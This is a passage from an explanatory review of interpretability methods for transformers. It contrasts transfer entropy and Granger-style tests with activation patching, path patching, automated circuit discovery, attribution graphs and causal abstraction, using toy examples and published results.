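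An intermediate amount of conditioning doesn't avoid the problem, because conditioning does more than subtract the influence of other signals. In *Information Flows?*, James, Barnett and Crutchfield (2015) consider a bit Y that follows the same rule as the adder's last digit, where the two inputs are a series of coin tosses, X, and Y's previous value. Transfer entropy attributes the whole bit to X because it conditions on Y's past first. Conditioning on X first would attribute the whole bit to Y's past. Attention can combine signals in a similar way, since a head's attention weights depend on the match between a query and a key, which different earlier heads may have supplied.

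Deterministic relationships also violate faithfulness, so independence no longer shows that two variables lack a causal connection. *Factored space models* (2024) gives an example that resembles the residual stream. X is a list of numbers, Y is their mean, and Z is Y plus noise. If we know the whole list, knowing the mean doesn't help us predict Z any better, even though Z was calculated from the mean. *Causal discovery for time series from multiple datasets with latent contexts* (2023) describes how a standard algorithm analyses a chain from X to Y to Z in which Y is a function of X. The algorithm deletes the link from Y to Z and finds no link from X to Z, so Z appears to have no cause.

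Activations are also nearly continuous, which creates a problem with the size of transfer entropy scores. Bian and Bollt (2025), in *The problem of infinite information flow*, prove that when one continuous variable is an exact function of others, transfer entropy is typically either zero or infinite. Estimates are finite because analysts have limited data or sort the values into bins. In one of their examples, a rule multiplies a number between 0 and 1 by d and keeps only the part after the decimal point. With 300 bins, the measured information is 5.0 nats for d = 2 and 3.4 nats for d = 10. With 3,000 bins, both figures would rise by 2.3 nats. The ranking is meaningful, but the values depend on the number of bins. If noise is added to the rule instead of binning the values, the result depends only on the amount of noise, so the ranking disappears too.

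### Perfect copies

Yuan and Shou illustrate the effect of determinism with two series that copy each other:

X(t) = Y(t−1),
Y(t) = X(t−1).

Each series completely controls the other's next value. But X(t) also equals X(t−2), so X's own past predicts it perfectly, and Y's past can't improve the prediction. The same is true for Y, so neither series Granger-causes the other.

The example comes from *Information Flows in Causal Networks* (Ay and Polani, 2006), which compares it with a system in which neither series affects the other and each flips its own value at every step. If one series starts at 0 and the other at 1, both systems produce the same recordings, with each series alternating between 0 and 1, so transfer entropy is zero in both. However, changing X at one moment would change Y at the next in the original example but not in the comparison system.

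Transfer entropy detects the influence again when copying is unreliable. If the series start at random and each copy has a 10 per cent chance of being wrong, the transfer entropy in each direction is 0.15 nats. It falls to 0.04 nats when the chance is 1 per cent, and to zero when copying is perfect. The score therefore falls as each series controls the other more completely. *Confounding Ghost Channels and Causality* (2020) describes a similar pair of signals with adjustable coupling. Transfer entropy vanishes when there is no coupling and also when the coupling becomes deterministic, while a measure based on intervention vanishes only when there is no coupling.

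In simulations of two interacting species, Yuan and Shou found that a standard Granger software package rejected fully deterministic data as unsuitable, which is more helpful than a score of zero. We probably can't count on this warning with transformer recordings, because varied text makes each signal look irregular.

They also tested convergent cross mapping, a method intended for deterministic systems. It assumes that if X drives Y, Y's history contains traces of X. The analyst finds moments when Y's recent history was similar and checks whether X was also similar at those moments. The method worked well without noise when the second species had its own outside driver. It worked poorly without that driver, probably because the first species then controlled the second so closely that they moved in step. A transformer's components all process the same text, so they have no separate outside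 drivers and seem closer to the case where the method worked poorly.

### Two heads with the same recordings

A smaller example shows why more data can't solve the problem. Suppose the input is a single bit, x. Heads A and C are in the same layer, and both output x. Head B, in the next layer, copies A and ignores C.

All three heads output 0 when x is 0 and 1 when x is 1, so A and C have identical recordings. If x is a fair coin toss, each provides 0.69 nats of information about B when we test it alone, and none when we condition on the other. No statistic calculated from these recordings can distinguish A from C, even with a billion prompts. But when x is 1, setting A to 0 changes B to 0, while setting C to 0 leaves B at 1.

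Ay and Polani analysed the same arrangement. The conditional information was zero, while their intervention-based measure gave one bit, the maximum possible. They also found a second rule for B that would produce the same recordings but respond differently to interventions. There are many such rules, and the table lists five. Each column on the right shows B's output after one intervention.

| What B computes | B in the recordings | x = 1, A set to 0 | x = 1, C set to 0 | x = 0, A set to 1 |
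|---|---|---|---|---|
| Copies A | Equal to x | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Copies C | Equal to x | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 only if A and C are both 1 | Equal to x | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 if A or C is 1 | Equal to x | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Copies x from the embedding | Equal to x | 1 | 1 | 0 |

Three interventions are enough to distinguish all five rules, but a single one isn't, because setting A to 0 has no effect in three of the rows, including one where B uses A.

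Knowing the architecture doesn't solve this problem. Janzing, Balduzzi and colleagues (2012) note in *Quantifying causal influences* that even with the full causal graph, observation can't reveal how a variable responds to combinations of causes that never occur. In the toy network, A and C never disagree, so recordings can't show how B would respond if they did. *Efficient Neural Causal Discovery without Acyclicity Constraints* (2021) likewise concludes that only interventional data can identify the causes of deterministic variables. For a trained network, we could also work out the answer from B's weights, but this would no longer be a test based on recordings.

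Two real heads are unlikely to match exactly. If C differed from A on one prompt in a thousand, a dataset of 10,000 prompts would contain about ten that could show which head B copies. With enough data and a suitable statistical model, we could identify that head. But nearly all the evidence would come from a few unusual prompts, where other components may also behave unusually.

The opposite problem arises when a component hardly varies. Suppose we test the induction circuit on prompts of the form "Mrs ___ opened the letter. Mrs", changing only the name. The early head marks the second token as "preceded by Mrs" every time. Because the mark is always the same, it can't help predict anything, even though the later head couldn't find the name without it. *Information Theoretic Measures of Causal Influences during Transient Neural Events* (2022) describes a similar failure in brain recordings.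 When researchers align trials to an event, transfer entropy can miss an influence that is the same in every trial, however large it is.

### Where the variation comes from

Apart from tiny rounding differences, the activations of an ordinary transformer vary only with the text it reads. The experimenter chooses that text, so the choice is an intervention, but on the input rather than on a component. Randomly chosen prompts can show how changing a word affects components A and B, but not whether the effect on B passed through A. We could infer that it did if the word could reach B only through A, but every token enters the residual stream, which B can also read directly or through other components.

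Each simulated neuron in Cadotte and colleagues' chain had its own random input, whereas a new token reaches all the components of a transformer together.

When a model writes text, software usually draws each token at random according to the model's probabilities. Suppose the model gives "Tindall" a probability of 70 per cent and "Hargreaves" 30 per cent. Generating many continuations from the same starting text is then a randomised experiment, and comparing the "Tindall" continuations with the "Hargreaves" ones shows how the choice of name affects all later activations. But it doesn't show which heads passed the effect on to one another, because all the heads received the same name within each continuation. If the software always picks the most likely token, the name is no longer randomised.

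Bai equates next-token prediction with Granger inference because a language model uses earlier tokens to predict the next one. This comparison is about how earlier text predicts later text. It doesn't imply that a Granger test could find the connections between the attention heads that make the prediction.

Some of the looped models that Blayney and colleagues studied do have internal randomness, because they start from a random state. Its effect may not last long, though. In a version of Llama that other researchers converted to use loops, the linear part of the update alone would eventually halve the difference between two starting states, roughly, on every loop. At that rate, less than 1 per cent would remain after eight loops. The random state also enters at the beginning of the loop rather than at a particular head, so it would still act as a common driver. Giving one head its own variation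 would require adding noise to it, which is an intervention.

### What carries over from brain imaging

The table compares the problems of fMRI with those of an ordinary transformer, assuming the analyst can record every component as the model processes text it did not write.

| Status | Problem | In fMRI | In a transformer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vanishes | Blood delay | The signal lags neural activity by seconds, and the lag varies between regions | The recording is the activation itself |
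| Vanishes | Sensor noise | Noise can hide true links and create false ones | Recordings are exact apart from rounding |
| Vanishes | Hidden regions | An unrecorded region may drive two others | The analyst can record every component, although sparse autoencoder features leave out part of each activation |
| Vanishes | Slow sampling | Influence passes between regions faster than the scanner takes pictures | The analyst can record every layer at every token |
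| Remains | Common drivers | Shared inputs and blood flow affect many regions | The prompt affects every component, and conditioning on it fully removes true links too |
| Remains | Redundant signals | Regions with similar activity compete for credit | Heads with similar outputs compete for credit |
| Remains | Changing statistics | Activity and the blood response vary over time | Correlations change with token position, and weights change with depth |
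| New | Determinism | Neural activity contains random variation | Complete conditioning makes every score zero |
| New | No past along depth | Each region has a continuing history | A head computes only once per token |
| New | Links with no lag | Signals take time to travel between regions | Layers influence each other at the same token position |
| New | Lags that depend on content | Delays depend largely on anatomy | Attention selects positions according to the text |

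## How do interventions establish a circuit?

The components of an ordinary transformer do not vary independently, but an intervention can make one do so. Researchers set one activation to a value it would not otherwise have on a given prompt, then let the rest of the network run as usual. Most methods for finding circuits build on this experiment.

### Replacing one activation

The usual form of the experiment, activation patching, needs two prompts with different answers. The clean prompt might be "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to", where the answer is "Mary". In the corrupted prompt Mary gives the drink, so the answer is "John". We measure the logit difference, which here is the score for "Mary" minus the score for "John". The experiment then takes three runs:

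1. Run the clean prompt and store every activation. The logit difference is 3.
2. Run the corrupted prompt. The logit difference is −1, because the model now prefers "John".
3. Run the corrupted prompt again, but replace one head's output with the output stored from the clean run. Later layers compute as normal. The logit difference is now 2.

The recovery is the share of the gap that this one replacement closes:

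(patched − corrupted) / (clean − corrupted) = (2 − (−1)) / (3 − (−1)) = 75 per cent.

Recoveries for different heads need not add up to 100 per cent. A second head could also recover 75 per cent by itself.

We can also patch in the opposite direction, by putting a corrupted activation into the clean run. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (Bayat Makou, Niu et al., 2026) describes this as a test of whether the component is necessary, and the version above as a test of whether it is sufficient. The two tests can give different results. If either of two heads is enough to produce "Mary", corrupting one of them in the clean run changes nothing, but restoring one in the corrupted run fully restores the answer. If the model needs both heads, corrupting one in the clean run destroys the answer, and restoring only one in the corrupted run doesn't help.

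Unlike prediction, patching can establish that the network responds to a component. In the earlier example, it would show that head B responds to A and not to C, although A and C have identical recordings. A common driver can't explain the result, because the prompt stays the same while A changes. If the model's answer changes too, A is relevant to the behaviour, at least for the prompts and replacement values in the experiment.

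### Patching one connection

When a patch changes the answer, the effect may have passed through any number of later components. *Interpretability in the Wild* (Wang, Variengien et al., 2022) introduced path patching to isolate one connection. Because the residual stream is a sum, we can change one of its terms in the input to a single later component.

To test the link from head A to a later head B, we run the clean prompt and replace A's output with its corrupted value, but only in B's input. We keep the other heads that could relay the change at their clean outputs. We then let everything after B run normally and measure how much the logit difference falls. Wang and colleagues let the feed-forward layers between A and B respond to the change, so a "direct" link in their results can pass through those layers but not through another attention head.

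Path patching works equally well when A and B act at the same token position, where the influence lacks the lag that a Granger test requires.

### The indirect-object circuit

In 2022, Wang and colleagues used path patching to explain how GPT-2 small completes sentences like the one about Mary and John. The task is called indirect object identification because Mary is the indirect object. Across 100,000 sentences, the model gave the right name a higher logit than the wrong one 99.3 per cent of the time, with an average difference of 3.56. The corrupted prompts contained three unrelated names, so no name was the obvious answer.

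They worked backwards from the output. They first patched the direct path from each head to the logits, and found three heads in layers 9 and 10 that strongly favoured the right name. At the last position, these "name movers" attend mostly to "Mary" and copy what they attend to. To find out why the name movers attend to "Mary" rather than "John", they patched the paths into the name movers' queries. This led to four heads in layers 7 and 8, which attend to the second "John" and steer the name movers away from that name. Those four heads depend on earlier heads that detect the repetition, including induction heads. The output of the induction heads indicates where "John" first appeared, whereas in the "Mrs Tindall" example it predicts the next word.

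The circuit therefore finds the names, discards the one that occurs twice and outputs the other. It contains 26 of the model's 144 heads. Some of them make the right answer less likely, perhaps because this limits the penalty when the model is wrong.

To test the circuit, Wang and colleagues replaced the output of every head outside it with that head's average over the random-name prompts. The heads in the circuit produced 87 per cent of the full model's logit difference. But a smaller circuit, without the opposing heads and some of the backup heads, came even closer to the full model, so matching the output is not enough to show that a circuit is complete.

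A stricter test is to remove the same heads from the circuit and from the full model, and check that performance drops equally in both. The 26-head circuit passed when the removed heads were chosen at random or made up a whole class. But a deliberate search found sets of heads whose removal left a gap of 3.09 between the circuit and the model, nearly as large as the original logit difference, which showed that parts of the model outside the circuit were still doing the task.

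The best evidence for the algorithm came from a prediction about new sentences. If the model relies on repetition, repeating Mary's name as well as John's should cause more errors. When Wang and colleagues added a sentence such as "Mary had a good day", the model gave the wrong name a higher probability than the right one 23 per cent of the time, up from 0.7 per cent. When the added sentence repeated John's name instead, this happened 0.4 per cent of the time. They acknowledged that somebody could have thought of these sentences without knowing the circuit.

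### Automating the search

Tracing a circuit by hand is slow. Automated circuit discovery (ACDC) starts with the whole network and tries removing one connection at a time. It replaces the activation that passes along the connection with its corrupted value, then uses KL divergence to compare the model's next-token probabilities with the original ones. If the divergence is below a threshold, ACDC leaves the connection corrupted. A higher threshold gives a smaller circuit that reproduces the model less closely.

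A circuit found by deleting components one at a time can contain unnecessary parts. *Formal Mechanistic Interpretability* (Hadad, Katz and Bassan, 2026) gives the example of a toy network that combines its components' output bits by XOR. One component outputs the right answer, and two others output identical bits that cancel. Removing any one of the three breaks the circuit, so a search that tests only single deletions keeps all three. Removing both cancelling components at once would leave a correct circuit with a single component.

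ACDC also takes a lot of compute, because it tests each connection separately. Bayat Makou and colleagues needed about 736 hours of GPU time to extract circuits from five models with at most 1.4 billion parameters. The largest of these models has 80,581 possible connections.

Attribution patching avoids separate tests by using gradients. A gradient measures how much the output would change in response to a tiny change in an activation. Multiplying it by the actual difference between the two runs gives an estimate of the patch's effect:

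effect ≈ (corrupted activation − clean activation) · gradient.

Two forward passes, one on each prompt, give the activations, and one backward pass gives the gradients for every component. These three passes are enough to estimate all the effects, however many there are.

The estimate fails where the output doesn't change linearly with the activation. Suppose the output rises one-for-one with an activation until the activation reaches 1, then stays flat. If the clean activation is 2 and the corrupted one is 0, the true effect is −1. But the gradient at 2 is zero, so the estimated effect is zero. A common improvement, integrated gradients, averages the gradient over several points between the two runs, which takes more passes. With points at 0.4, 0.8, 1.2, 1.6 and 2, the average gradient is 0.4 and the estimate is −0.8.

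### How accurate are these methods?

*MIB* (Mueller, Geiger and colleagues, 2025) is a benchmark that compares methods for finding circuits on the same tasks and models. Each method scores the network's connections, and the benchmark uses the scores to build circuits of ten sizes, from 0.1 per cent of the network to all of it. For each circuit, it patches everything outside the circuit and compares the resulting logit difference with the full model's. The error is the average mismatch across sizes, and a perfect score is zero.

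They also trained a model to implement a circuit they had chosen in advance, then measured how reliably each method ranked the circuit's true connections above false ones. A score of 1 is perfect, and guessing gives about 0.5. The table shows results for the methods that replace activations with those from a contrasting prompt.

| Method | Ranking in the known circuit (higher is better) | Error, GPT-2 small, indirect objects | Error, Qwen-2.5, indirect objects | Error, Qwen-2.5, multiple choice |
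|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random scores | 0.44 | 0.75 | 0.72 | 0.73 |
| Patching each connection exactly | 0.28 | 0.02 | 0.49 | 0.36 |
| Attribution patching | 0.73 | 0.03 | 0.15 | 0.07 |
| Integrated gradients over inputs | 0.71 | 0.03 | 0.02 | 0.08 |
| Integrated gradients over activations | 0.81 | 0.03 | 0.01 | 0.05 |

Exact patching did worse than its approximations in every column except GPT-2 small. This may be partly because it was so slow that Mueller and colleagues used fewer examples. They also point out that the effects of removing connections one at a time may not predict the effect of removing many together. An intervention can therefore measure each effect correctly and still lead to a poor circuit.

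Errors were larger on harder tasks. In Llama-3.1 8B, attribution patching had an error of 0.18 on challenging school science questions, compared with 0.01 on identifying indirect objects. *Findings of the BlackboxNLP 2025 Shared Task* (2025) reports that the most effective improvements in a later competition using the benchmark were combining several methods and filtering out components with unstable effects.

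The ranking of methods also depends on the test. Bayat Makou and colleagues compared ACDC with integrated gradients at equal circuit sizes on a copying task. In the four larger models, ACDC's circuits kept 79 to 99 per cent of the full model's accuracy, while those from integrated gradients kept 2 to 15 per cent, possibly because picking the highest-scoring connections can leave pieces that don't join up. The benchmark's average also gives large circuits most of the weight, so a method can score well on it and still do badly at the small sizes typical of ACDC.

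### Attribution graphs

Attention heads and feed-forward layers are large units that may each do several unrelated things. *Circuit Tracing* (Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues, 2025) draws circuits between features instead. It replaces the model's feed-forward layers with a cross-layer transcoder, which resembles a sparse autoencoder but is trained to reproduce the feed-forward layers' outputs rather than its own input. Each feature reads the residual stream at one layer and can write to all later layers.

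With this replacement in place, an 18-layer model chose the same next token as the original on 50 per cent of test prompts. To study one prompt, Ameisen and colleagues add the missing part of each activation back as a fixed error term and freeze the attention weights at their original values. The output then matches exactly, and one feature's direct influence on another becomes a simple product:

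influence = activation of the first feature × weight between them.

These influences form the attribution graph. It can have millions of connections, so researchers then prune it to the parts that matter most for the output. For the prompt "The National Digital Analytics Group (N", which the model completes with "DAG", the graph has separate paths from "Digital", "Analytics" and "Group" to features that promote their first letters.

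A replacement model can match the original model's output on a prompt without working the same way. Ameisen and colleagues therefore ablated features in the original model and compared the effects on later features with those the attribution graph implied, finding a rank correlation of 0.72. Perturbing the original and replacement models also gave fairly similar results one layer later, but the discrepancies grew over further layers. An attribution graph is thus a good source of hypotheses about a circuit, and interventions on the original model test them.

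Freezing attention hides part of circuits like "Mrs Tindall". Ameisen and colleagues tried a similar prompt about an aunt called Sally on Claude 3.5 Haiku. Their graph connected the earlier "Sally" to the prediction "Sally", but did not show why the model attended to that word. It left out the early head's contribution, which is half of the induction circuit.

### Backups and joint causes

When Wang and colleagues removed all the name movers in GPT-2 small at once, the logit difference fell by only 5 per cent, because other heads, which they called backup name movers, took over. They suspected that this self-repair came from dropout, a training technique that randomly disables parts of the network. Ablation alone would have suggested that the name movers hardly mattered. Path patching to the output had revealed the name movers because it kept the other heads at their original values, so the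 backups couldn't compensate.

*Missed Causes and Ambiguous Effects* (Mueller, 2024) distinguishes backups from overdetermination, in which several causes act at once and each is enough to produce the effect. If two people throw rocks that hit a bottle together, stopping one of them would not save the bottle. Testing components one at a time can miss both causes in the same way. Backups are easier to find because they become visible once the main component is removed. Mueller noted that nobody had yet demonstrated overdetermination in a large language model. The effects of several components usually add up, so each still makes some measurable difference.

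Later work has confirmed that single patches can mislead. *Multi-component Causal Tracing in Large Language Models* (Yan, Wei et al., 2026) patched pairs of heads in GPT-2 small and found joint effects that differed from the sum of their separate effects. *LLMs Process Lists With General Filter Heads* (Sen Sharma, Rogers et al., 2025) studied how Llama-70B picks items from a list and found that patching one head often had too little effect, partly because the model had backups for that head.

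Both groups responded by learning which components to patch together. They give each component a number between 0 and 1 that sets how much of its activation to replace, then use gradients to find a small set of components with a large joint effect. In GPT-2 medium, Yan and colleagues found such a set 229 times faster than by building it one component at a time, with nearly as good results. The search doesn't test every combination, so the set could be missing components.

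Even when each link in a circuit diagram has been verified individually, the end of a chain may not depend on its beginning. Mueller retells a philosopher's example in which a boulder rolls towards a hiker, who ducks and survives. The boulder caused the ducking and the ducking caused the survival, but the hiker would also have survived without the boulder. Likewise, A may influence B, and B may influence the model's answer, while changing A leaves the answer the same.

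However, keeping only components that affect the final answer can hide the explanation. An earlier study of how Pythia-70M continues numbered lists found a feature for "next item" that had no apparent cause. When Mueller traced the causes of that feature instead of the causes of the answer, the circuit gained features for individual numbers, lists of numbers and increasing sequences.

### Contrasts, measures and unnatural states

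The corrupted prompt determines what we can find by patching. If we change only the name in "Mrs Tindall opened the letter. Mrs", the early head's mark is the same in both prompts, so patching it has no effect. A Granger test on such prompts misses it too. With patching, we can fix this by changing the first "Mrs" to "Mr" instead. The mark then differs between the runs, and restoring it helps the later head find "Tindall".

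Which components appear to matter also depends on the outcome measure. Logit difference misses a component that raises the scores of "Mary" and "John" equally, although that component may help the model predict a name rather than some other word. Researchers also disagree about whether to include heads that oppose the right answer. Leaving them out improves the circuit's performance but makes it a less accurate description of the model. Mueller and colleagues therefore score these two aims separately in their benchmark.

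Replacement values can also put the network in a state it would never reach on a real input. Setting a head's output to zero is arbitrary, and later components may depend on its usual value. An average can be just as unnatural. If two neurons' joint activations always lie on a circle, their average falls inside the circle, where no real input would put them. Using an activation from another prompt avoids that problem for a single component, but there may still be no prompt that produces the resulting combination of old and new activations.

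These choices can change whether a whole circuit appears to work. When Bayat Makou and colleagues replaced all activations outside their circuits with zeros, the circuits in the larger models fell to nearly chance accuracy, although they had worked well when the replacements came from corrupted prompts. Hadad and colleagues found a related weakness in image models, where tiny changes to an input could make a circuit disagree with the full network. Their method can prove that the circuit and the network agree over a continuous range of inputs, but they tested it on standard vision models rather than language models.

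### More than one circuit

The search may return different circuits even when the task and method stay the same. Bayat Makou and colleagues had five Pythia models read a series of unrelated words, then its beginning again, and predict the word that had followed the first time. The researchers varied how common the words were in the training text, created three datasets for each condition, and used ACDC to extract 75 circuits.

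The circuits for common and rare words may share mechanisms, even though they looked different. Connections that appeared for only one group of words also improved accuracy on other groups, with 81 to 97 per cent of the benefit carrying over. In all but the smallest model, the connections shared by at least three of the five conditions accounted for nearly all of the circuits' performance.

Repeated searches with equally common words also gave different circuits. In the largest model, only 21 to 27 per cent of connections appeared in all three. Yet each circuit performed about as well on the other datasets as on its own. Removing a whole circuit reduced accuracy to zero or almost zero, so each circuit was necessary as a whole, even though many of its individual connections were replaceable. To check that their tests could detect real differences, Bayat Makou and colleagues trained small transformers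 to use two separate rules, which the tests distinguished.

The method used to evaluate a circuit can hide this variation. Many studies keep every outgoing connection of any component in the circuit, including connections the search rejected. In the largest Pythia model, this raised the measured accuracy of the shared core by 85 percentage points.

In *Causal Head Gating*, Nam, Conklin and colleagues (2025) found similar variation in Llama 3 models with one to eight billion parameters. They gave every attention head a learned gate that could reduce the head's output, and repeated the learning process ten times per task. Overall, 84 per cent of heads helped or hindered a task in at least one run. Fewer than 2 per cent helped in every run on grammar questions, compared with 18 to 38 per cent in mathematics. Many heads therefore seem to matter only in combination with whichever others remain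 active.

A single patching study can show that a circuit is sufficient for a behaviour, or that removing it destroys the behaviour, but not that it is the only circuit that would pass the same test.

### From connections to algorithms

In *Revealing Algorithmic Deductive Circuits for Logical Reasoning*, Nguyen, Dang and Inoue (2026) applied patching to much newer models, using Llama-3.1-8B, Phi-4 and two Qwen3 models solving logic puzzles. They changed a fact or a rule in the corrupted prompt to look separately for heads that read the facts and heads that select which one to use. About 3 per cent of heads handled these steps. Removing those heads reduced performance greatly on logic benchmarks but only slightly on a test of general knowledge.

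This is good evidence that the heads are relevant, and the intervention is more selective than the microprocessor lesions. But neither a predictive score nor the effect of a patch shows what a component computes. A head that stores a fact and a head that helps another head find it could have the same effect on the answer.

Causal abstraction sets a stricter standard for claims about an algorithm. The researcher writes the proposed algorithm as a small causal model, then matches each of its variables to part of the network. When the researcher changes a variable in the model and makes the corresponding change in the network, both should give the same answer.

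Mueller and colleagues illustrate this with addition. The school method carries a one in 17 + 25, because 7 + 5 = 12, but carries nothing in 30 + 47. If we compute 17 + 25 using the carry from 30 + 47, the method gives 32 instead of 42. We then run the network on 17 + 25 and replace only the activations that supposedly represent the carry with those from 30 + 47. If the network also answers 32, this supports the claim that these activations represent the carry. An answer of 77 would suggest that we had transferred the whole result, and an unpredictable answer would suggest that we had only disrupted the network's computation.

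The score is the proportion of such swaps in which the network and the algorithm agree. For the carry, the best score was 65 per cent in Llama-3.1 8B and 44 per cent in Gemma-2 2B. These scores are weak support for the school method as a full account, although a better way of locating the variable could raise them. On easy science questions, the proposed algorithm finds the position of the right option and then retrieves its letter. The best scores were 84 to 88 per cent for the position and 99 to 100 per cent for the letter.

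Passing the test doesn't make an algorithm unique either. Bayat Makou and colleagues cite work on tiny networks trained on logical functions, in which several different algorithms passed the test for the same network. The test also shows a match only for the kinds of input the researcher tried.

The effect of an intervention can depend heavily on the task and the order of the prompt, as it did for the list-processing heads in Llama-70B. Sen Sharma and colleagues proposed that these heads encode a condition such as "is this a fruit?", which the model then applies to each item. They took the heads' queries from a prompt asking for a fruit and put them into a prompt asking for a vehicle from a different list. In 86 per cent of cases, the model chose the fruit in the new list. Swapping the same heads' queries worked almost as well for people's professions, but in only 4 per cent of cases for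 words that rhyme. The swap also worked poorly when the question came before the list, apparently because the model instead marked the matching items as it read them.

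## What happened when time-lagged measures were applied to artificial networks?

Interventions let us check predictive scores. We could compute the transfer entropy from one attention head to another, then patch the first head and see whether the second responds. No published study appears to do this for a language model. Researchers have mostly used time-lagged measures on artificial networks for other purposes, such as improving training. The closest check is a 2026 study that scored attention heads with a time-lagged measure and then removed the high-scoring ones.

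### The previous image as the past

An image classifier processes each picture separately, so its units have no history within one picture. In *Transfer entropy-based feedback improves performance in artificial neural networks*, Herzog, Tetzlaff and Wörgötter (2017) used the previous picture as the past. They treated each of 1,280 units in AlexNet, an eight-layer network, as either on or off. The transfer entropy from unit i to unit j was the information that i's response to the previous picture gave about j's response to the current one, once j's own previous response was known.

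They added weak feedback connections from later layers to earlier ones, choosing pairs whose transfer entropy was below a threshold. Accuracy on CIFAR-10, a standard set of small photographs in ten classes, rose from 85.5 to 94.6 per cent. Shuffling the feedback weights reduced accuracy to 18 per cent, so the placement of the feedback mattered.

The scores probably didn't measure influence between units. The trained network keeps nothing from one picture to the next, so unit i's response to one picture can't affect unit j's response to the next. If the pictures come in random order, i's response can't predict j's either, and the score should be close to zero for every pair, connected or not. Herzog and colleagues report an average of 0.8 before they added feedback, near the maximum of 1 bit for an on-or-off signal, and it is unclear why the average is so high. They also set the strength of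 each feedback connection by the distance between the two layers, not by the score, and scores tended to be lower between distant layers. Much of the benefit may therefore come from adding long-range feedback.

### Speeding up training

Moldovan, Cataron and Andonie (2021), in *Learning in Feedforward Neural Networks Accelerated by Transfer Entropy*, computed transfer entropy while a network was learning, with the previous training example as the past. This makes slightly more sense, because the weights change after each example, so one example can affect the response to the next. They multiplied the usual change to each weight by (1 − T), where T is the transfer entropy between the two neurons it connects.

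On each of ten standard datasets, the modified network trained for fewer passes through the data before reaching a target accuracy or the limit on passes. Its final accuracy was higher on six datasets and lower on four. On the toy problem of learning XOR, it needed 62 passes on average, compared with 250 for the ordinary network (the paper reports 349.9, but its ten runs average 249.9). That comparison used a learning rate that suited the modified network. At a higher rate, the ordinary network generally learned faster.

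Moldovan and colleagues mention negative values of T and say that T rarely goes beyond 6 in either direction. The transfer entropy between two on/off signals can't be negative or exceed 1 bit, so values outside that range can't be the amount of information that one neuron's past gives about another. When T is 6, the multiplier is −5, so the weight moves five times as far as usual and in the opposite direction.

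The same group extended the method to convolutional networks, the usual kind of image classifier, in *Learning in Convolutional Neural Networks Accelerated by Transfer Entropy* (Moldovan, Caţaron and Andonie, 2024). They applied it only to the last two layers, because including the convolutional layers of even a simple network would have added three days to each pass. On CIFAR-10, the network reached its target in five passes instead of six, but training took 10,550 seconds instead of 492.

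Two details suggest that the method wasn't finding important connections. Accuracy still improved significantly when Moldovan and colleagues calculated scores for a randomly chosen tenth of the neurons. The scores also jumped at the start of every pass, which they attribute to reshuffling the training images. Reshuffling doesn't change which neurons connect to which, so if they are right, the scores partly measure the order of the images.

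A later paper by the group, *Information Plane Analysis Visualization in Deep Learning via Transfer Entropy* (Moldovan, Caţaron and Andonie, 2024), plots how the scores between layers fall during training. It states that transfer entropy is not a definitive test for causality, and notes that Granger himself used the term "temporally related" in 1977.

None of these experiments compared the scores with the effect of changing a neuron. Better training can't replace that comparison, because dropout also improves training even though it disables parts of a network at random.

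### A transfer entropy without a past

Some work uses the name "transfer entropy" for a different measurement. In *MLP Can Be A Good Transformer Learner*, Lin, Lyu and colleagues (2024) wanted to remove attention layers from DeiT-B, a transformer that classifies images. They define transfer entropy as the entropy of the network's output minus the output's entropy when they ablate the source layer by masking it. The formula doesn't involve the past of the source layer or the output layer.

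The score helped them choose which attention layers to remove. They repeatedly picked the layer with the smallest score, then gradually faded out the chosen layers while retraining the rest. DeiT-B could lose 5 of its 12 attention layers without becoming less accurate. Removing six lowered accuracy by 0.3 per cent, compared with 7 per cent for six layers chosen at random.

Even as a measure of an intervention's effect, the score discards a lot of information, because Lin and colleagues estimate entropy from the standard deviation of each output channel across a batch of images. If masking a layer changed the output for every image but left these standard deviations the same, the score would be zero. Patching would detect the change because it compares outputs for the same input.

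### Synergy and redundancy

The most extensive time-lagged study of language models ranks attention heads by two other quantities, called synergy and redundancy. They come from partial information decomposition, which divides the information that two sources give about a target into four parts:

total = redundant + unique to source 1 + unique to source 2 + synergistic.

Redundant information is available from either source. In the earlier toy network, heads A and C always gave the same output, so all the information they provided about head B was redundant. Synergistic information is available only from both sources together, as with the last digit of the adder's sum. Unique information is available from only one of the sources.

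We can measure the total and the amount that each source gives alone, but this leaves four unknowns and three equations. The analyst therefore needs a separate rule for redundancy. A common one takes the smaller of the two single-source amounts:

redundancy = min( I(source 1; target), I(source 2; target) ).

*Claims of emergence in AI should be grounded in information decomposition* (Riedl and Rosas, 2026) describes this rule as standard for Gaussian variables but possibly unsuitable for others, where it gives an upper bound on redundancy. Researchers have proposed many alternatives, some with incompatible aims. Overestimating redundancy also inflates synergy, because the four parts must add up to the same total.

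### The synergistic core

Urbina-Rodriguez, Fountas and colleagues (2026), in *A Brain-like Synergistic Core in LLMs Drives Behaviour and Learning*, borrowed their method from a study of the human brain. They gave language models six kinds of prompt, from correcting grammar to imagining humans who live underwater, and had the models write 100 tokens in response to each. At every token, they recorded the length (L2 norm) of each attention head's output vector. This gave a series of 100 numbers for each head and prompt, with token position serving as time.

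For each pair of heads, they then decomposed the information that the two current values give about the two values at the next token. Because both the sources and the targets come in pairs, this version has 16 terms instead of four. They used two of these terms, persistent redundancy and persistent synergy. Persistent redundancy is information that each head carries on its own, both now and at the next token. Persistent synergy is information available only from the two heads together, at both times. They averaged each quantity over all the pairs that included a given head, ranked the heads on both, and subtracted one rank from the other.

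Heads in the middle layers were mostly synergistic, and heads in the early and late layers were mostly redundant. The team called the middle region the synergistic core. They found the same pattern in Gemma 3, Llama 3 and Qwen 3 models, and in DeepSeek V2 Lite, where they measured "experts", separate blocks that the model uses only a few of for each token. The earlier study had found more synergy in human brain regions associated with complex thought, and more redundancy in those that handle sensation and movement.

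To test whether the architecture alone produces the pattern, the team examined Pythia-1B at several stages of training. The peak in the middle layers was absent at the earliest stages and emerged gradually during training, so the architecture isn't enough to produce it. But each version of the model generated its own responses, and an untrained model presumably generates gibberish, so training changed the text as well as the heads. Giving every version the same text would separate the two effects.

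### Removing and disturbing the heads

Urbina-Rodriguez and colleagues then intervened on the models. They switched off heads one after another, starting with the most synergistic, and measured how far the next-token probabilities moved from those of the intact model. They gave both versions the text that the intact model had written, which kept small differences from accumulating. In all four models they tested, including DeepSeek, where they removed experts instead of heads, the probabilities changed more than when they used a random order.

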